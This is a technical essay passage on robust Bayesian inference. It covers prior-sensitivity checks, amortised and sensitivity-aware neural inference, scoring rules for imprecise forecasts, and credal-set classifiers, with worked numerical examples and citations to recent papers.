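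One of their tests predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference. They gave every coefficient the same prior, a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The results looked unremarkable, but the check returned a sensitivity of 0.12 for the wrist coefficient. Wrists vary much less than abdomens (a variance of 0.83 against 102.65), so a prior that was vague about the other coefficients pulled this one towards zero. After they rescaled the priors to the data, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity fell to 0.00.

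The prior that the check flagged was a mistake only because nobody had meant it to be informative. Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the warnings stop. They add that changing the original prior might have been wrong if it had expressed knowledge about wrists.

### The class is also a modelling choice

Power-scaling considers only a narrow family of priors. It can sharpen or flatten a normal prior but cannot move its centre, and it leaves a flat prior unchanged. Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that passes this check may still be sensitive to other changes. The ε-contamination class, by contrast, can move a tenth of the prior probability to any single value when ε = 0.1.

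Even two broad classes can lead to different decisions. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes several alternatives to contamination, including the *density ratio class*, which limits how far the odds between any two events can differ from those under the base prior. Suppose the limit is a factor of 2. Conditioning multiplies every prior by the same likelihoods, so the posterior odds can also differ from the base posterior odds by at most a factor of 2. The base posterior of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the odds across the class range from 4.5 to 18. The probability of A therefore ranges from 0.818 to 0.947, and the hospital should now switch, even though the data and base prior are the same.

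A statistician may well worry both that the base prior has missed something altogether, which the contamination class addresses, and that its weights are only roughly right, which the density ratio class addresses.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* takes the objection much further. It considers classes that contain every prior with a finite number of fixed features, such as its probabilities for a few events. When θ can vary in infinitely many ways, the same method can then give a range so wide that the data settle almost nothing. The usual reassuring results do hold if the class consists of, say, bell curves with a range of means and variances. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* proves that small changes to a prior have a limited effect on the posterior. It explains that this doesn't contradict the brittleness results, because two priors can agree on any finite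 list of features and still be far apart.

So a range means little without the class of priors that produced it. Reporting where the decision changes partly solves this problem. The hospital's statistician could say that the base prior's recommendation holds as long as no more than 7.7 percent of the prior is free to vary. The statistician then doesn't have to choose ε, but still has to choose contamination over another kind of class. The hospital also learns more from this threshold than from the figure of 0.9 alone.

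### Why a network trained on simulations uses one prior

Neural networks can reduce the computation needed for repeated updating. In *amortised inference*, a researcher trains a network once and can then obtain a posterior for each new data set almost instantly. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the usual procedure. The researcher draws a value of θ from a prior, runs a simulator with that value to produce data x, and repeats this many times. One network learns to compress each data set into a few summary numbers, and a second turns these numbers into a distribution over θ.

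Training adjusts both networks to lower the average of −log q(θ | x), where q(θ | x) is the density they assign to the θ that produced the data x. This average equals a constant plus the average *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the true posterior and q, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero only when they are the same. With enough simulations and a large enough network, the output therefore approaches the posterior under the prior the researcher drew from.

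Suppose the simulator draws a coin's chance of heads from a flat prior and tosses the coin ten times. The network is trained to predict the next toss. Among simulated coins with 7 heads in 10 tosses, the next toss lands heads 8/12 of the time, so the network learns to return 0.667. If the simulator instead draws the chance of heads from a Beta prior with a = b = 50, the network learns to return 57/110, or 0.518, for the same 7 heads in 10 tosses.

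If half the simulated coins in training come from each prior and the network's input doesn't indicate which, the network learns one answer for the combined population instead of a separate answer for each prior. Seven heads in ten tosses has a probability of 0.091 under the flat prior and 0.120 under the other, so the combined answer weights the two priors' answers by 0.43 and 0.57, which gives 0.582. The proportions the researcher chose for the simulations have become a second-order distribution, and the network has averaged over it.

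### In-context learning as inference under one prior

Something similar may happen in large language models. *In-context learning* is the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. On the Bayesian account, the training data are a mixture of many sources or tasks, and the prompt is evidence about which one is relevant. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes the prediction of y from a prompt x as a sum over hidden "concepts" c,

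p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) p(c | x).

The frequency of each concept in training acts as its prior probability, and the sum averages the concepts into a single prediction, as with the coins.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error of such a model into two parts. The first is the gap between the model and the best Bayesian predictor for the training mixture, which the paper bounds in terms of the number and length of the training prompts. The second comes from uncertainty about which task the prompt describes. It doesn't depend on the model and shrinks only as the prompt gets longer. So, on this theory, a perfectly trained model would still have one prior, the one implicit in its training data.

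Real models fit this account only in part. In its review of earlier experiments, *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reports that capable *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models, come close to the Bayesian answer on the kinds of task they were trained on, including mixtures of several kinds. They depart from it on other kinds of task. In linear regression, the method a transformer in effect applies also changes with the diversity of its training tasks, so its effective prior may not be the one its designer intended.

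Another test needs no knowledge of the training data. Suppose a model gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.6. Under any prior that treats the order of observations as irrelevant, this must equal the average of the probabilities it would give heads on the following toss after seeing a head and after seeing a tail, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4. If those later probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the average is 0.58 and the model fails the test. *Learning Source Structure* cites a 2024 study that found such violations in language models. A model that fails is not exactly updating a single prior of this kind. But failure is not evidence that it holds a set of such priors, because every prior in the set would have to pass the test.

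Changing the training objective does not by itself produce a set either. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) compares several objectives and types of network. An objective based on the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence worked best for prediction, but all the methods compared still aim at one posterior for each data set.

### Networks that take the prior as an input

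The coin network had to average because its input didn't show which prior applied. If the researcher adds that information to the input, the same simulations can train it to return 0.667 for one prior and 0.518 for the other. Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023) train networks this way in *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*. For each simulation, they first draw a setting C, which determines the prior, then draw θ from that prior and generate data x. Training lowers the average of −log q(θ | x, C). Afterwards, the analyst can supply any C from the range covered in training.

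With ideal training, the network would return the correct posterior for every C, however often each had come up. The frequencies affect where the network is most accurate, but they don't act as weights in an average, as they would if the priors were simply mixed.

Elsemüller and colleagues tested the method on three problems. The first was a model of the early spread of COVID-19, with priors that they power-scaled by factors between 0.5 and 2. With 16,384 simulations, the method's average error under the unscaled prior was 5.53, compared with 5.42 for networks trained on that prior alone. Extrapolating from smaller runs, they estimated that examining 1,000 priors would take 26 minutes, compared with 5,557 minutes (almost four days) with a separate network for each. The choice of prior affected the estimate of how noisy the case reports were but hardly changed the predicted course of the outbreak.

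The second problem was to predict when global warming will reach 1.5°C, given a map of temperatures in 2023. The analyst could vary the climate model, the emissions scenario and the prior. One prior was nearly uninformative, and the other was a bell curve centred on ten years from now and restricted to the future. The forecast depended strongly on the climate model but little on the prior or the scenario, so someone who varied only the prior would have reported much too narrow a range.

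The third test compared four models of how people make quick decisions. Elsemüller and colleagues combined 81 priors with 100 resampled versions of the data and an ensemble of 20 networks, which gave 162,000 sets of results. All 20 networks were nearly perfect on simulated data. On the real data, which were unlike what the simulators typically produced, the networks disagreed sharply, by much more than the effect of changing the prior. The range over priors from any one network would have looked reassuringly narrow, but such a range is informative only if the simulator and the network can be trusted on the data in question.

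The method also requires the priors to be part of the training, so an analyst who later thinks of a different kind of prior needs a new network. Still, the idea has become part of standard tools. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a software package for amortised inference, lets users add the width of a prior as an input. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) go further and describe the whole model to a single network by listing the components of its prior and likelihood. The network works for different numbers of unknowns and observations, and its results are competitive with slower standard methods. However, its output is always a bell-shaped approximation, which cannot represent a posterior with two separate peaks.

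### Changing the prior after training

An analyst who knows the training prior can sometimes replace it without retraining. If the likelihood stays the same, the posterior under a new prior is proportional to

old posterior × (new prior / old prior).

Power-scaling uses the same relation to reweight posterior draws. For 7 heads in 10 tosses, a flat prior gives a Beta(8, 4) posterior. Multiplying this by the ratio of a Beta(50, 50) prior to the flat prior, then normalizing, gives a Beta(57, 53) posterior and a 0.518 probability of heads on the next toss. This calculation is not possible with a network that returns only the prediction 0.667, because many different posteriors have that mean. Reweighting also requires the old prior to give some weight to every value that the new prior allows.

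Recent methods apply the relation to *diffusion models*, which generate a draw from the posterior by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a network supplies the direction in which the posterior density rises fastest. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains that an analyst can add to this direction a term that accounts for the ratio of the new prior to the old one at the current noise level.

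*PriorGuide* (2025) tests such a correction on a network trained under a flat prior over a square. For a problem whose posterior has two peaks, the corrected results closely matched the true posterior under the new prior. The method was more accurate than the uncorrected network in all of the paper's main tests. In most of them it was also more accurate than a competing method trained in advance on many priors, especially when the new prior was strong. Unlike the competing method, it can handle priors under which unknowns are correlated. *Spectra* (2026) uses an exact formula for the correction, but the formula applies only to priors that differ from the old one in certain structured ways. It reports accurate results on six benchmark problems, even under large changes of prior.

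With any of these networks, the analyst still has to supply the set of priors. The network returns one posterior for each prior it receives, and the analyst searches over the priors for the lowest and highest answers. The lowest of 1,000 slightly inaccurate answers will often come from a prior for which the network errs downwards, which makes the range too wide. Trying too few priors can also distort the range, by making it too narrow. The most extreme members of an ε-contamination class put a lump of probability on a single value, so a network trained only on power-scaled bell curves cannot be expected to reproduce the hospital's range of 0.771 to 0.925.

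### Training against the worst prior

Another approach uses the set during training, so that nobody has to supply priors afterwards. Qiu and Luedtke (2020), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge*, describe what they know by a set of priors Γ and train a network to have the lowest possible average error under whichever prior in Γ is worst for it. If R(d, P) is the average error of an estimator d when P is the true distribution of the data, they look for the d that minimises

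the maximum over π in Γ of Σ π(P) R(d, P).

(In general the sum is an integral.) This is Γ-maximin with errors in place of utilities, and statisticians call the resulting estimator *Γ-minimax*. Γ contains every prior that meets a finite list of conditions, such as some quantity having a prior mean between 45 and 50.

Qiu and Luedtke use a linear program as the opponent in this training, rather than a second neural network. They begin with a finite grid of possible distributions and estimate the network's error on each. Because the average error is linear in the prior probabilities, a linear program can find the prior on the grid that gives the highest average error among those satisfying the conditions. They then adjust the network slightly to reduce its error under that prior and repeat this thousands of times. Next they enlarge the grid, favouring distributions that fit the prior information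 and on which the network does badly. They stop when the larger grid hardly raises the worst-case error.

In their main test, the network sees a sample of 100 organisms and must predict how many new species a further 200 will contain. The simulated population copied a real survey with 1,088 observations in 188 categories, and the expected number of new species is about 48. The network received two existing estimates as inputs and started from their average. Those two estimates had average squared errors of 265 and 146 on this population.

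| Prior information | Prior mean between | At least 95% probability between | Network's error | Network's error, worst prior found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 and 50 | 40 and 55 | 22 | 36 |
| Weak | 40 and 55 | 30 and 65 | 56 | 85 |
| Almost none | 35 and 60 | 20 and 75 | 76 | 108 |

With strong information, the network was typically wrong by about 5 species, compared with 12 for the better of the existing estimates. But all three sets of priors are centred on 47.5, almost exactly the right answer, so the test shows only how useful correct information is. Qiu and Luedtke also did not compare the network with one trained under a single prior from the same set, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from using a set.

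In a second test, the network estimated *entropy*, a measure of diversity for which a very good estimator already exists. The average squared error fell from 0.041 to 0.033 with strong information and rose to 0.046 with almost none. Under the worst prior found, the network still did better than the existing estimator in every case. One would expect this trade-off from guarding against the worst prior.

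The simplest test also has a theoretical solution. The network sees ten numbers between 0 and 1 and must estimate the mean of the distribution they came from, knowing in advance only that the prior expectation of this mean is 0.3. In theory, the best estimate for guarding against every prior in this set is 0.072 plus 0.760 times the sample average, and training produced almost the same values. An ordinary Bayesian would give the same estimate using a single Beta prior that counts for as much as √10, or about 3.2, earlier observations averaging 0.3. That prior depends on the planned number of observations, since for n observations it counts for as much as √n earlier ones.

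The network also does not keep the set of priors. Suppose all ten numbers are 1. One prior in Γ gives equal probability to two possibilities: either each number is 1 with a chance of 0.1 and otherwise 0, or every number is 0.5. The ten 1s rule out the second possibility, so the estimate under this prior is now 0.1, and similar priors give estimates arbitrarily close to 0. Another prior gives a probability of 0.7 to the numbers always being 0 and 0.3 to their always being 1, so its estimate is now 1. An agent that updated every prior would have estimates from almost 0 to 1, while the trained estimator returns 0.83. This is resolute choice, since training fixes the response to every possible data set in advance, and it gives a definite estimate where the updated set allows almost any value between 0 and 1. But someone who sees only the 0.83 cannot tell how far the priors disagree.

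Qiu and Luedtke do not offer intervals, because they do not know which measure of error would correctly balance an interval's width against its reliability. They also acknowledge that their stopping rule cannot guarantee a network close to the optimum. If the grid lacks the distributions on which the network does worst, training may stop while the set still contains a much worse prior.

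## Whether a training loss can reward an honest set

Networks that take a prior as an input give a range of answers only because an analyst supplies the priors. A system could output a set of probabilities itself if some training loss were lowest exactly when the set was honest. The usual losses work this way for single probabilities. Statisticians and philosophers, thinking mostly of human forecasters, have asked whether any score can do the same for sets, and most of their answers are negative.

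### How a loss elicits a single probability

Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain has probability p, reports q, and pays the squared error as a penalty, which is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it does not. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster does best only by reporting q = p. A score is *strictly proper* if a forecaster expects to do best on it only by reporting its true belief. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is also strictly proper, and most classifiers and language models train on it.

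As with the networks trained on simulated coins, the frequencies in the training data take the place of a belief, and the average loss is lowest when the output matches those frequencies.

### One number from an interval

Suppose the forecaster believes only that the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7. It still has to report one number and is still scored by squared error. The *regret* of a report q under p is its expected squared error minus that of the best report under p, which equals (q − p)².

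| Report | Expected loss if p = 0.5 | Expected loss if p = 0.7 | Worst expected loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

A forecaster who minimises the worst expected loss, as Γ-maximin requires, reports 0.5, while one who minimises the worst regret reports 0.6. The belief gives no reason to prefer either answer. Under Γ-maximin the answer also depends on the score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (2025), describe another strictly proper score, with a penalty of 1 − 3q² + 2q³ for rain and 2q³ for no rain. The two penalties are equal at q = 0.577, so the Γ-maximin forecaster would report that instead of 0.5.

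An ordinary score can still reveal a forecaster's set if someone asks for every report that the forecaster's decision rule permits. Schervish and colleagues show that a forecaster with the set {0.5, 0.7} will list only those two numbers under E-admissibility, everything from 0.5 to 0.7 under maximality, and only 0.5 under Γ-maximin. As with choices between bets, gaps in the set show up under E-admissibility but not under maximality. But the score applies to one report at a time and gives the forecaster no reason to list every permitted report, and training also settles on one output.

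Another approach, based on Walley's interpretation of lower expected values as buying prices, is to ask the forecaster at what prices they would buy or sell a ticket worth 1 if it rains. Schervish and colleagues point out that a forecaster who suspects the other party of knowing the weather can avoid every loss by buying only at 0 and selling only at 1. These prices suggest complete ignorance, whatever the forecaster believes.

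### Scoring the interval as a whole

A more direct idea is to score the interval itself. The forecaster reports a lower probability L and an upper probability U, and receives a penalty that depends on both numbers and on the weather. The score is strictly proper if, whichever interval the forecaster holds, they strictly prefer reporting it to reporting any other. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that no score is strictly proper if the penalty is a single real number that depends only on the report and the outcome and changes continuously with the report.

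For rain, the reason is that an interval has two endpoints, L and U, while a penalty is a single number. Suppose a strictly proper score existed. Forecasters would have no reason to report the interval they held if another had a lower penalty in one kind of weather and no higher penalty in the other. So any two intervals with the same penalty for rain must also have the same penalty for no rain, and a forecaster who held one would have no reason to report it rather than the other. The penalty for rain must therefore be different for every interval. But L and U can vary separately, and no continuous function can give a different number to every point of a two-dimensional region. A discontinuous function could, but it would be useless for training, which needs a loss that changes smoothly as the network changes.

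The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield reached a related conclusion in 2017. She argued that for any imprecise credence over two possibilities, such as rain and no rain, some precise credence is at least as accurate whichever possibility is true. Suppose the penalty for an interval is the average of the squared errors at its two ends. The interval from 0.5 to 0.7 then gets a penalty of 0.17 if it rains and 0.37 if it does not, while a precise 0.6 gets 0.16 and 0.36. A more lenient score could count only the end nearer the truth, which lowers the interval's penalties to 0.09 and 0.25. But then the interval from 0 to 1 gets no penalty whatever happens, so someone who knows that a coin is fair would get a lower penalty by feigning ignorance and reporting that interval than by reporting 0.5.

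Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, use a slightly more general form of the theorem against James Joyce, who defended sets of probabilities against the charge from dilation. Joyce also holds that closeness to the truth is what makes credences rational or irrational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that he cannot keep both views along with his other assumptions about accuracy. Joyce would give up the assumption that a single number can measure inaccuracy. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would rather give up strictness and require only that an agent expect its own credences to be at least as accurate as any others. This may be acceptable as a standard of rationality, but it doesn't help with training, because a tie between an honest set and a dishonest one doesn't move the network towards the honest one.

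### Lexicographic scores and two kinds of error

Seidenfeld and colleagues also give a *lexicographic* score, which has two parts instead of a single number. The forecaster compares reports by the first part and uses the second only to break ties. The score is based on squared error and is strictly proper for forecasters who use Γ-maximin, either by itself or to choose among E-admissible reports.

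A simple example shows why the two parts must stay separate. Suppose the first part pays L − L²/2 if it rains and −L²/2 if it does not. For the forecaster with the interval from 0.5 to 0.7, the lowest expected payment is 0.5L − L²/2, which is highest at L = 0.5. The second part uses the same formula for a report M of the lower probability of no rain. The best report is M = 0.3, which gives U = 1 − M = 0.7, so the forecaster does best by reporting both ends honestly.

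If the forecaster instead receives the sum of the two payments, it does best to report a precise 0.5, with L = M = 0.5. This pays 0.25 whatever the weather, while the honest report's lowest expected value is 0.23. Making the first payment a thousand times larger doesn't restore the honest report, because the forecaster would still choose M = 0.5. Ordinary training minimises a single number, so it cannot use the lexicographic version.

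The philosopher Jason Konek keeps the score a single number but changes what it measures. Someone who reports an interval from L to U will buy tickets on rain at any price up to L and sell them at any price from U upwards. They can go wrong by accepting a bet that loses or by declining one that would have won. A wider interval leads to fewer losing bets but more missed winning ones. Konek's scores are a weighted average of the two errors, and the weights can favour caution or boldness.

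Suppose that ticket prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that losing bets get 60 percent of the weight. A forecaster with a precise probability of 0.6 then minimizes the expected penalty by reporting an interval from 0.5 to about 0.69. With equal weights, the same forecaster would report 0.6. The width therefore comes from the weights, and with any fixed weights most intervals are never the best report. For example, an interval from 0.4 to 0.8 is best only if losing bets get about 71 percent of the weight.

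Konek accepts that different sets call for different scores. He aims to show that for every coherent set, some score of this kind makes it undominated, meaning that no other report does better in every state. *Scoring imprecise forecasts* (2023) describes a limit on this project and credits the limit to Van Camp. Under one group of conditions, the penalty for a gamble can depend only on what it pays in the true state, and such penalties vindicate only a narrow class of sets. Even without this limit, a designer would have to know how wide the set should be before choosing the loss.

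### Distributions over distributions

Machine-learning researchers met a similar problem with second-order distributions. Many methods train a network to output, say, a Beta distribution over the chance of rain, in the hope that its spread will show how much the network does not know. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) analysed the losses that these methods use. The simplest loss averages an ordinary one over the distribution. If y is 1 for rain and 0 otherwise, the average squared error is

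(y − m)² + v,

where m is the mean of the distribution and v its variance. The variance only adds to the loss, so the best output has none. After 7 rainy days in 10, the network should report a chance of 0.7 with complete certainty, just as it should after 7 million in 10 million.

Designers therefore add a penalty for certainty, equal to λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. λ determines how uncertain the output is. Suppose it rained on 70 percent of days, the ordinary loss is logarithmic, and λ is 0.1. The best output is then a Beta(8, 4) distribution, which is the correct posterior under a flat prior after 7 rainy days in 10. But it is still the best output after ten million days, because the penalty applies to every observation. When Bengs and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the reported uncertainty ranged from zero to more than 80 percent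 of its maximum, depending on λ.

A designer could set λ to one divided by the number of days, which would give the correct posterior under a flat prior every time. The loss can then produce a sensible second-order distribution, but only because the designer has built in a prior and the right rate of learning. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about one's own ignorance seems to require a prior.

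In a later paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude that there "seems to be" no loss that rewards an honest second-order distribution as proper scores reward an honest probability. They offer proofs for two types of loss. One type is lower whenever the distribution gives the actual outcome a higher average probability. The other is sometimes lower for a distribution that gives the actual outcome a lower average probability, which can happen when the loss includes a strong penalty for certainty. They acknowledge that these two types do not cover every possible loss.

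A short argument shows that none of these losses can be strictly proper. Compare a forecaster who is sure that the chance of rain is 0.5 with one who thinks every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. Both expect rain with probability 0.5, so for any given report, a loss that depends only on the report and the weather has the same expected value for both. The same report is therefore best for both, although their honest reports would differ. According to the theorem for the first type of loss, such a loss cannot even be proper in the weaker sense that allows ties. That is too strong, because the squared error of the mean m belongs to this type and is proper in that sense, though it ignores everything about the distribution except its mean.

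The argument no longer applies if the learner sees two outcomes that depend on the same unknown chance. The forecaster who is sure of 0.5 gives two rainy days a probability of 1/4, while the other gives them 1/3, so a strictly proper score for pairs can distinguish the two forecasters. Repeated tosses of one coin provide such pairs, but Bengs and colleagues point out that in most machine learning each input comes with at most one outcome. Pairs would not solve the problem for credal sets, because a forecaster with a set would still have a range of probabilities for each pair of outcomes, and nothing in its belief would determine which one to report.

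### Telling the forecaster how the report will be used

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute these failures to the forecaster's indecision and try to remove that indecision. They first prove their own impossibility theorem, which does not assume continuity. They call a score for sets proper if, under every member of the forecaster's set, the honest report has at least as high an expected score as any other report.

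A completely ignorant forecaster's set contains every distribution. If a score is proper, then for each p, this forecaster's report of ignorance must have at least as high an expected score under p as a report of p. For a forecaster who believes exactly p, reporting p must score at least as high in expectation as reporting ignorance. The two expected scores are therefore equal, and someone who knows that the chance of rain is 0.6 gains nothing by reporting it instead of ignorance, so no score for sets is strictly proper. Singh and colleagues also conclude that a proper score must treat all reports alike. As a small exception, a score may still penalise a forecaster when something happens to which every distribution in the reported set gave probability zero.

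They then add a user of the forecast, who announces in advance a rule for turning a set into a decision, such as averaging the members or applying Γ-maximin. After receiving the report, the user takes the best action under that rule and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the resulting utility. The forecaster never does worse by reporting honestly, because an honest report leads the user to the action that is best by the forecaster's own set and the announced rule.

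However, other reports can do equally well. Singh and colleagues argue that this happens under every *Pareto-efficient* rule, meaning one that ranks an action at least as high as another whenever every member of the set does. The ties occur because different sets can lead the user to the same action. If the user acts on the midpoint of the rain interval, the forecaster gets the same reward for reporting 0.5 to 0.7, 0.4 to 0.8, or just 0.6. If the user applies Γ-maximin to squared error, every interval that contains 0.5 leads to the same action. Singh and colleagues found both kinds of tie when they simulated a forecaster with an interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

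Their solution is for the user to choose the rule at random after the report arrives. For rain, the user draws a weight w between 0 and 1 and acts on (1 − w)L + wU. The forecaster knows only how likely each weight is. If its true interval runs from a to b, it judges each possible draw by the same weighted average of a and b. With squared error and all weights equally likely, the expected extra loss from a report is

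[(L − a)² + (L − a)(U − b) + (U − b)²] / 3,

which is zero only if L = a and U = b. Reporting a precise 0.6 instead of the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 now costs an extra 0.0033. Singh and colleagues state the result for sets in general, provided that every weighting of the set's extreme members could come up. The user's best action must also change with every change in probability. Someone who only decides whether to take an umbrella would pay the same for many different reports.

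The result depends heavily on how the forecaster judges the draws. The random weight has no influence on the weather, so if the chance of rain is some fixed p, the honest interval makes the user act on a number that varies at random between 0.5 and 0.7, which adds 0.0033 to the expected squared error. Reporting 0.6 therefore has a lower expected error than reporting the interval under every probability in the forecaster's set, and a forecaster who used maximality would have to reject the honest report. The score rewards honesty only if the forecaster uses the user's weight to resolve its own indecision.

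A network trained on this score with ordinary data would learn a single probability instead of an interval. If it rains on 60 percent of the days that look alike to the network, the average loss is lowest when both ends are 0.6. For the network to learn two different ends, the outcomes have to depend on the weight. Suppose the designer has records from two weather stations, and that on otherwise similar days it rained 50 percent of the time at the first and 70 percent at the second. For each weight w, the designer could draw a fraction w of the training cases from the second station. The frequency of rain would then be 0.5(1 − w) + 0.7w, and the loss would be lowest with ends at 0.5 and 0.7. But the designer would have decided which sources mark the ends of the interval, much as an analyst decides which priors to give a network.

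Singh and colleagues do not test their score in training, and they leave applications to machine learning for future work. They note that some existing methods prepare a model for many possible losses or decision rules because the eventual user's choice is unknown, but they say these methods do not implement their score exactly.

### Where a set can still come from

The impossibility results all concern a fixed score that compares a reported set, or a second-order distribution, with what happened. No such score can be relied on to make honesty the single best policy for every belief. If a designer adds a loss term that rewards wider intervals, the intervals will widen, but their width will depend on the size of that term as well as on the evidence.

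A learned system can hold a set of probabilities without contradicting the theorems. A designer can update every member of a set of priors, train a separate model on each data source, or keep an ensemble's predictions separate. The designer can then train each member with an ordinary strictly proper loss, which is enough to make it accurate by its own data and assumptions. The loss does not determine which members the set should have, so the designer needs some other reason to think they cover the possibilities the evidence leaves open.

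## Classifiers that output sets of probabilities

In the past few years, researchers have built many classifiers, mostly for images, that output a credal set over the possible classes instead of a single distribution. Depending on the method, the width of the set can depend on the networks' random starting points, a number the designer picks, or the classifier's past errors.

### Taking the range over an ensemble

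Suppose three networks classify the same photograph.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Network 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Lower probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Upper probability | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation in Classification* (2024) introduces the *credal wrapper*, which takes the smallest and largest probability for each class. Its credal set is the *box* of all distributions within these bounds. For the event "cat or dog", the networks give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, so the lower probability is 0.7 and the upper probability is 0.9. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) notes that these two values are also the extremes over the convex hull of the three predictions.

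The box is usually larger than the convex hull, although the two are the same when there are only two classes. Here the box contains the distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although the only network that gives cat 0.6 gives dog 0.3. The difference can affect decisions. A bet that wins 1 on a cat and loses 1 on a dog has an expected value between −0.2 and 0.3 under the hull, but up to 0.4 under the box. If the alternative is a sure 0.35, maximality rules out the bet under the hull but allows it under the box.

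In a standard ensemble, all the networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random settings, so the width of the box shows how much those settings matter. The width also depends on the number of networks, because an extra network can widen the box but never narrow it. If the networks' probabilities for cat are like draws from a bell curve, the expected range is 2.3 standard deviations with 5 networks and 3.7 with 20, so the set gets about 60 percent wider with the same evidence. One variant, *credal ensembling*, discards outlying predictions to keep the set from growing too large, but the designer must then decide how many to discard.

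### Networks that predict bounds or beliefs

In *credal deep ensembles*, each network has two outputs per class, one for the lower probability and one for the upper. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) explains that the upper bounds are trained on all the examples, while the lower bounds are trained only on the examples with the highest loss, typically the hardest half. The width of the interval therefore depends on what share of the examples the designer counts as hard. Designers have to make some choice of this kind, because no ordinary loss rewards a network for reporting its interval truthfully. *CreINNs* (2024) also trains networks to output intervals, and averages the bounds of several networks. At least one distribution always fits within the averaged bounds, because the lower bounds still sum to at most 1 and the upper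 bounds to at least 1.

Wang and colleagues propose training ordinary networks on different shares of the data instead. If there are five networks, one learns from the hardest 50 percent of each batch, and the others from the hardest 62.5, 75, 87.5 and 100 percent. The classifier outputs the box over their predictions. Hard examples often belong to groups that are rare in the training data but might be more common later. Part of the box's width therefore comes from a guess about how future data could differ, which is closer to ignorance than width that comes from random settings.

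*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) develops *random-set networks*, which assign probability to sets of classes without dividing it among the members. For example, a network might assign 0.4 to {cat}, 0.2 to {dog}, 0.3 to {cat, dog} and 0.1 to {cat, dog, fox}. The lower probability of a cat is 0.4, the amount that can only go to cat. The upper probability is 0.8, because the amounts on the two larger sets could also go to cat. Ten classes have 1,023 non-empty subsets, so Manchingal restricts the network to the single classes and a limited number of larger sets, such as 20.

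Each training image still has one label, so it is unclear why any probability should stay on the larger sets. If an ordinary strictly proper loss trains the network's total belief in each set, the ideal belief in {cat, dog} is how often the label is either cat or dog. This equals the frequency of cat plus the frequency of dog, so no probability remains for the pair itself and the width is zero. Any width must then come from an imperfect fit or from extra terms in the loss.

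### Keeping every model that fits well enough

A more principled approach uses the *relative likelihood* of each model, which is the probability it gives the training labels divided by the highest probability any available model gives them. The classifier keeps every model whose relative likelihood is at least α and outputs the range of their predictions. This is the Alpha Cut rule applied to a whole class of models. For a coin that landed heads 7 times in 10 tosses, α = 0.5 keeps every chance of heads from 0.517 to 0.848. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the range is 0.644 to 0.752. The range narrows with more data, and the designer only has to choose α.

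Nobody can search the whole class of neural networks, so the width of the range of probabilities a classifier reports depends on how its designer searched. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, note that training many networks to reach chosen likelihoods takes a lot of computation and that the results tend to cluster near the best fit. Even a complete search might not help, because large networks can often fit the training data almost equally well and still disagree completely about an image unlike any in that data. For such an image, the full set could allow nearly any probability, as the set of all Beta priors does for a coin.

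Hofman and colleagues' *decalibration* avoids the search by altering the outputs of one trained network, without retraining it. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The method adds a constant t to the cat score for every image, and finds the smallest and largest t that keep the relative likelihood on the training data at or above α. These give the lower and upper probabilities of a cat. Repeating this for each class gives a box.

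Because t is the same for every image, the interval depends only on the network's original prediction. Adding t multiplies the odds of cat by a fixed factor. If that factor can be anything from 1/2 to 2, a prediction of 0.5 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.667, and a prediction of 0.99 becomes the interval from 0.980 to 0.995. So a strange image that the network confidently classifies as a cat gets the same narrow interval as a clear photograph of a cat with the same prediction. The set reflects doubt about whether the network favours a class in general, but adds no information about the particular image.

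### Conformal sets and sets of priors

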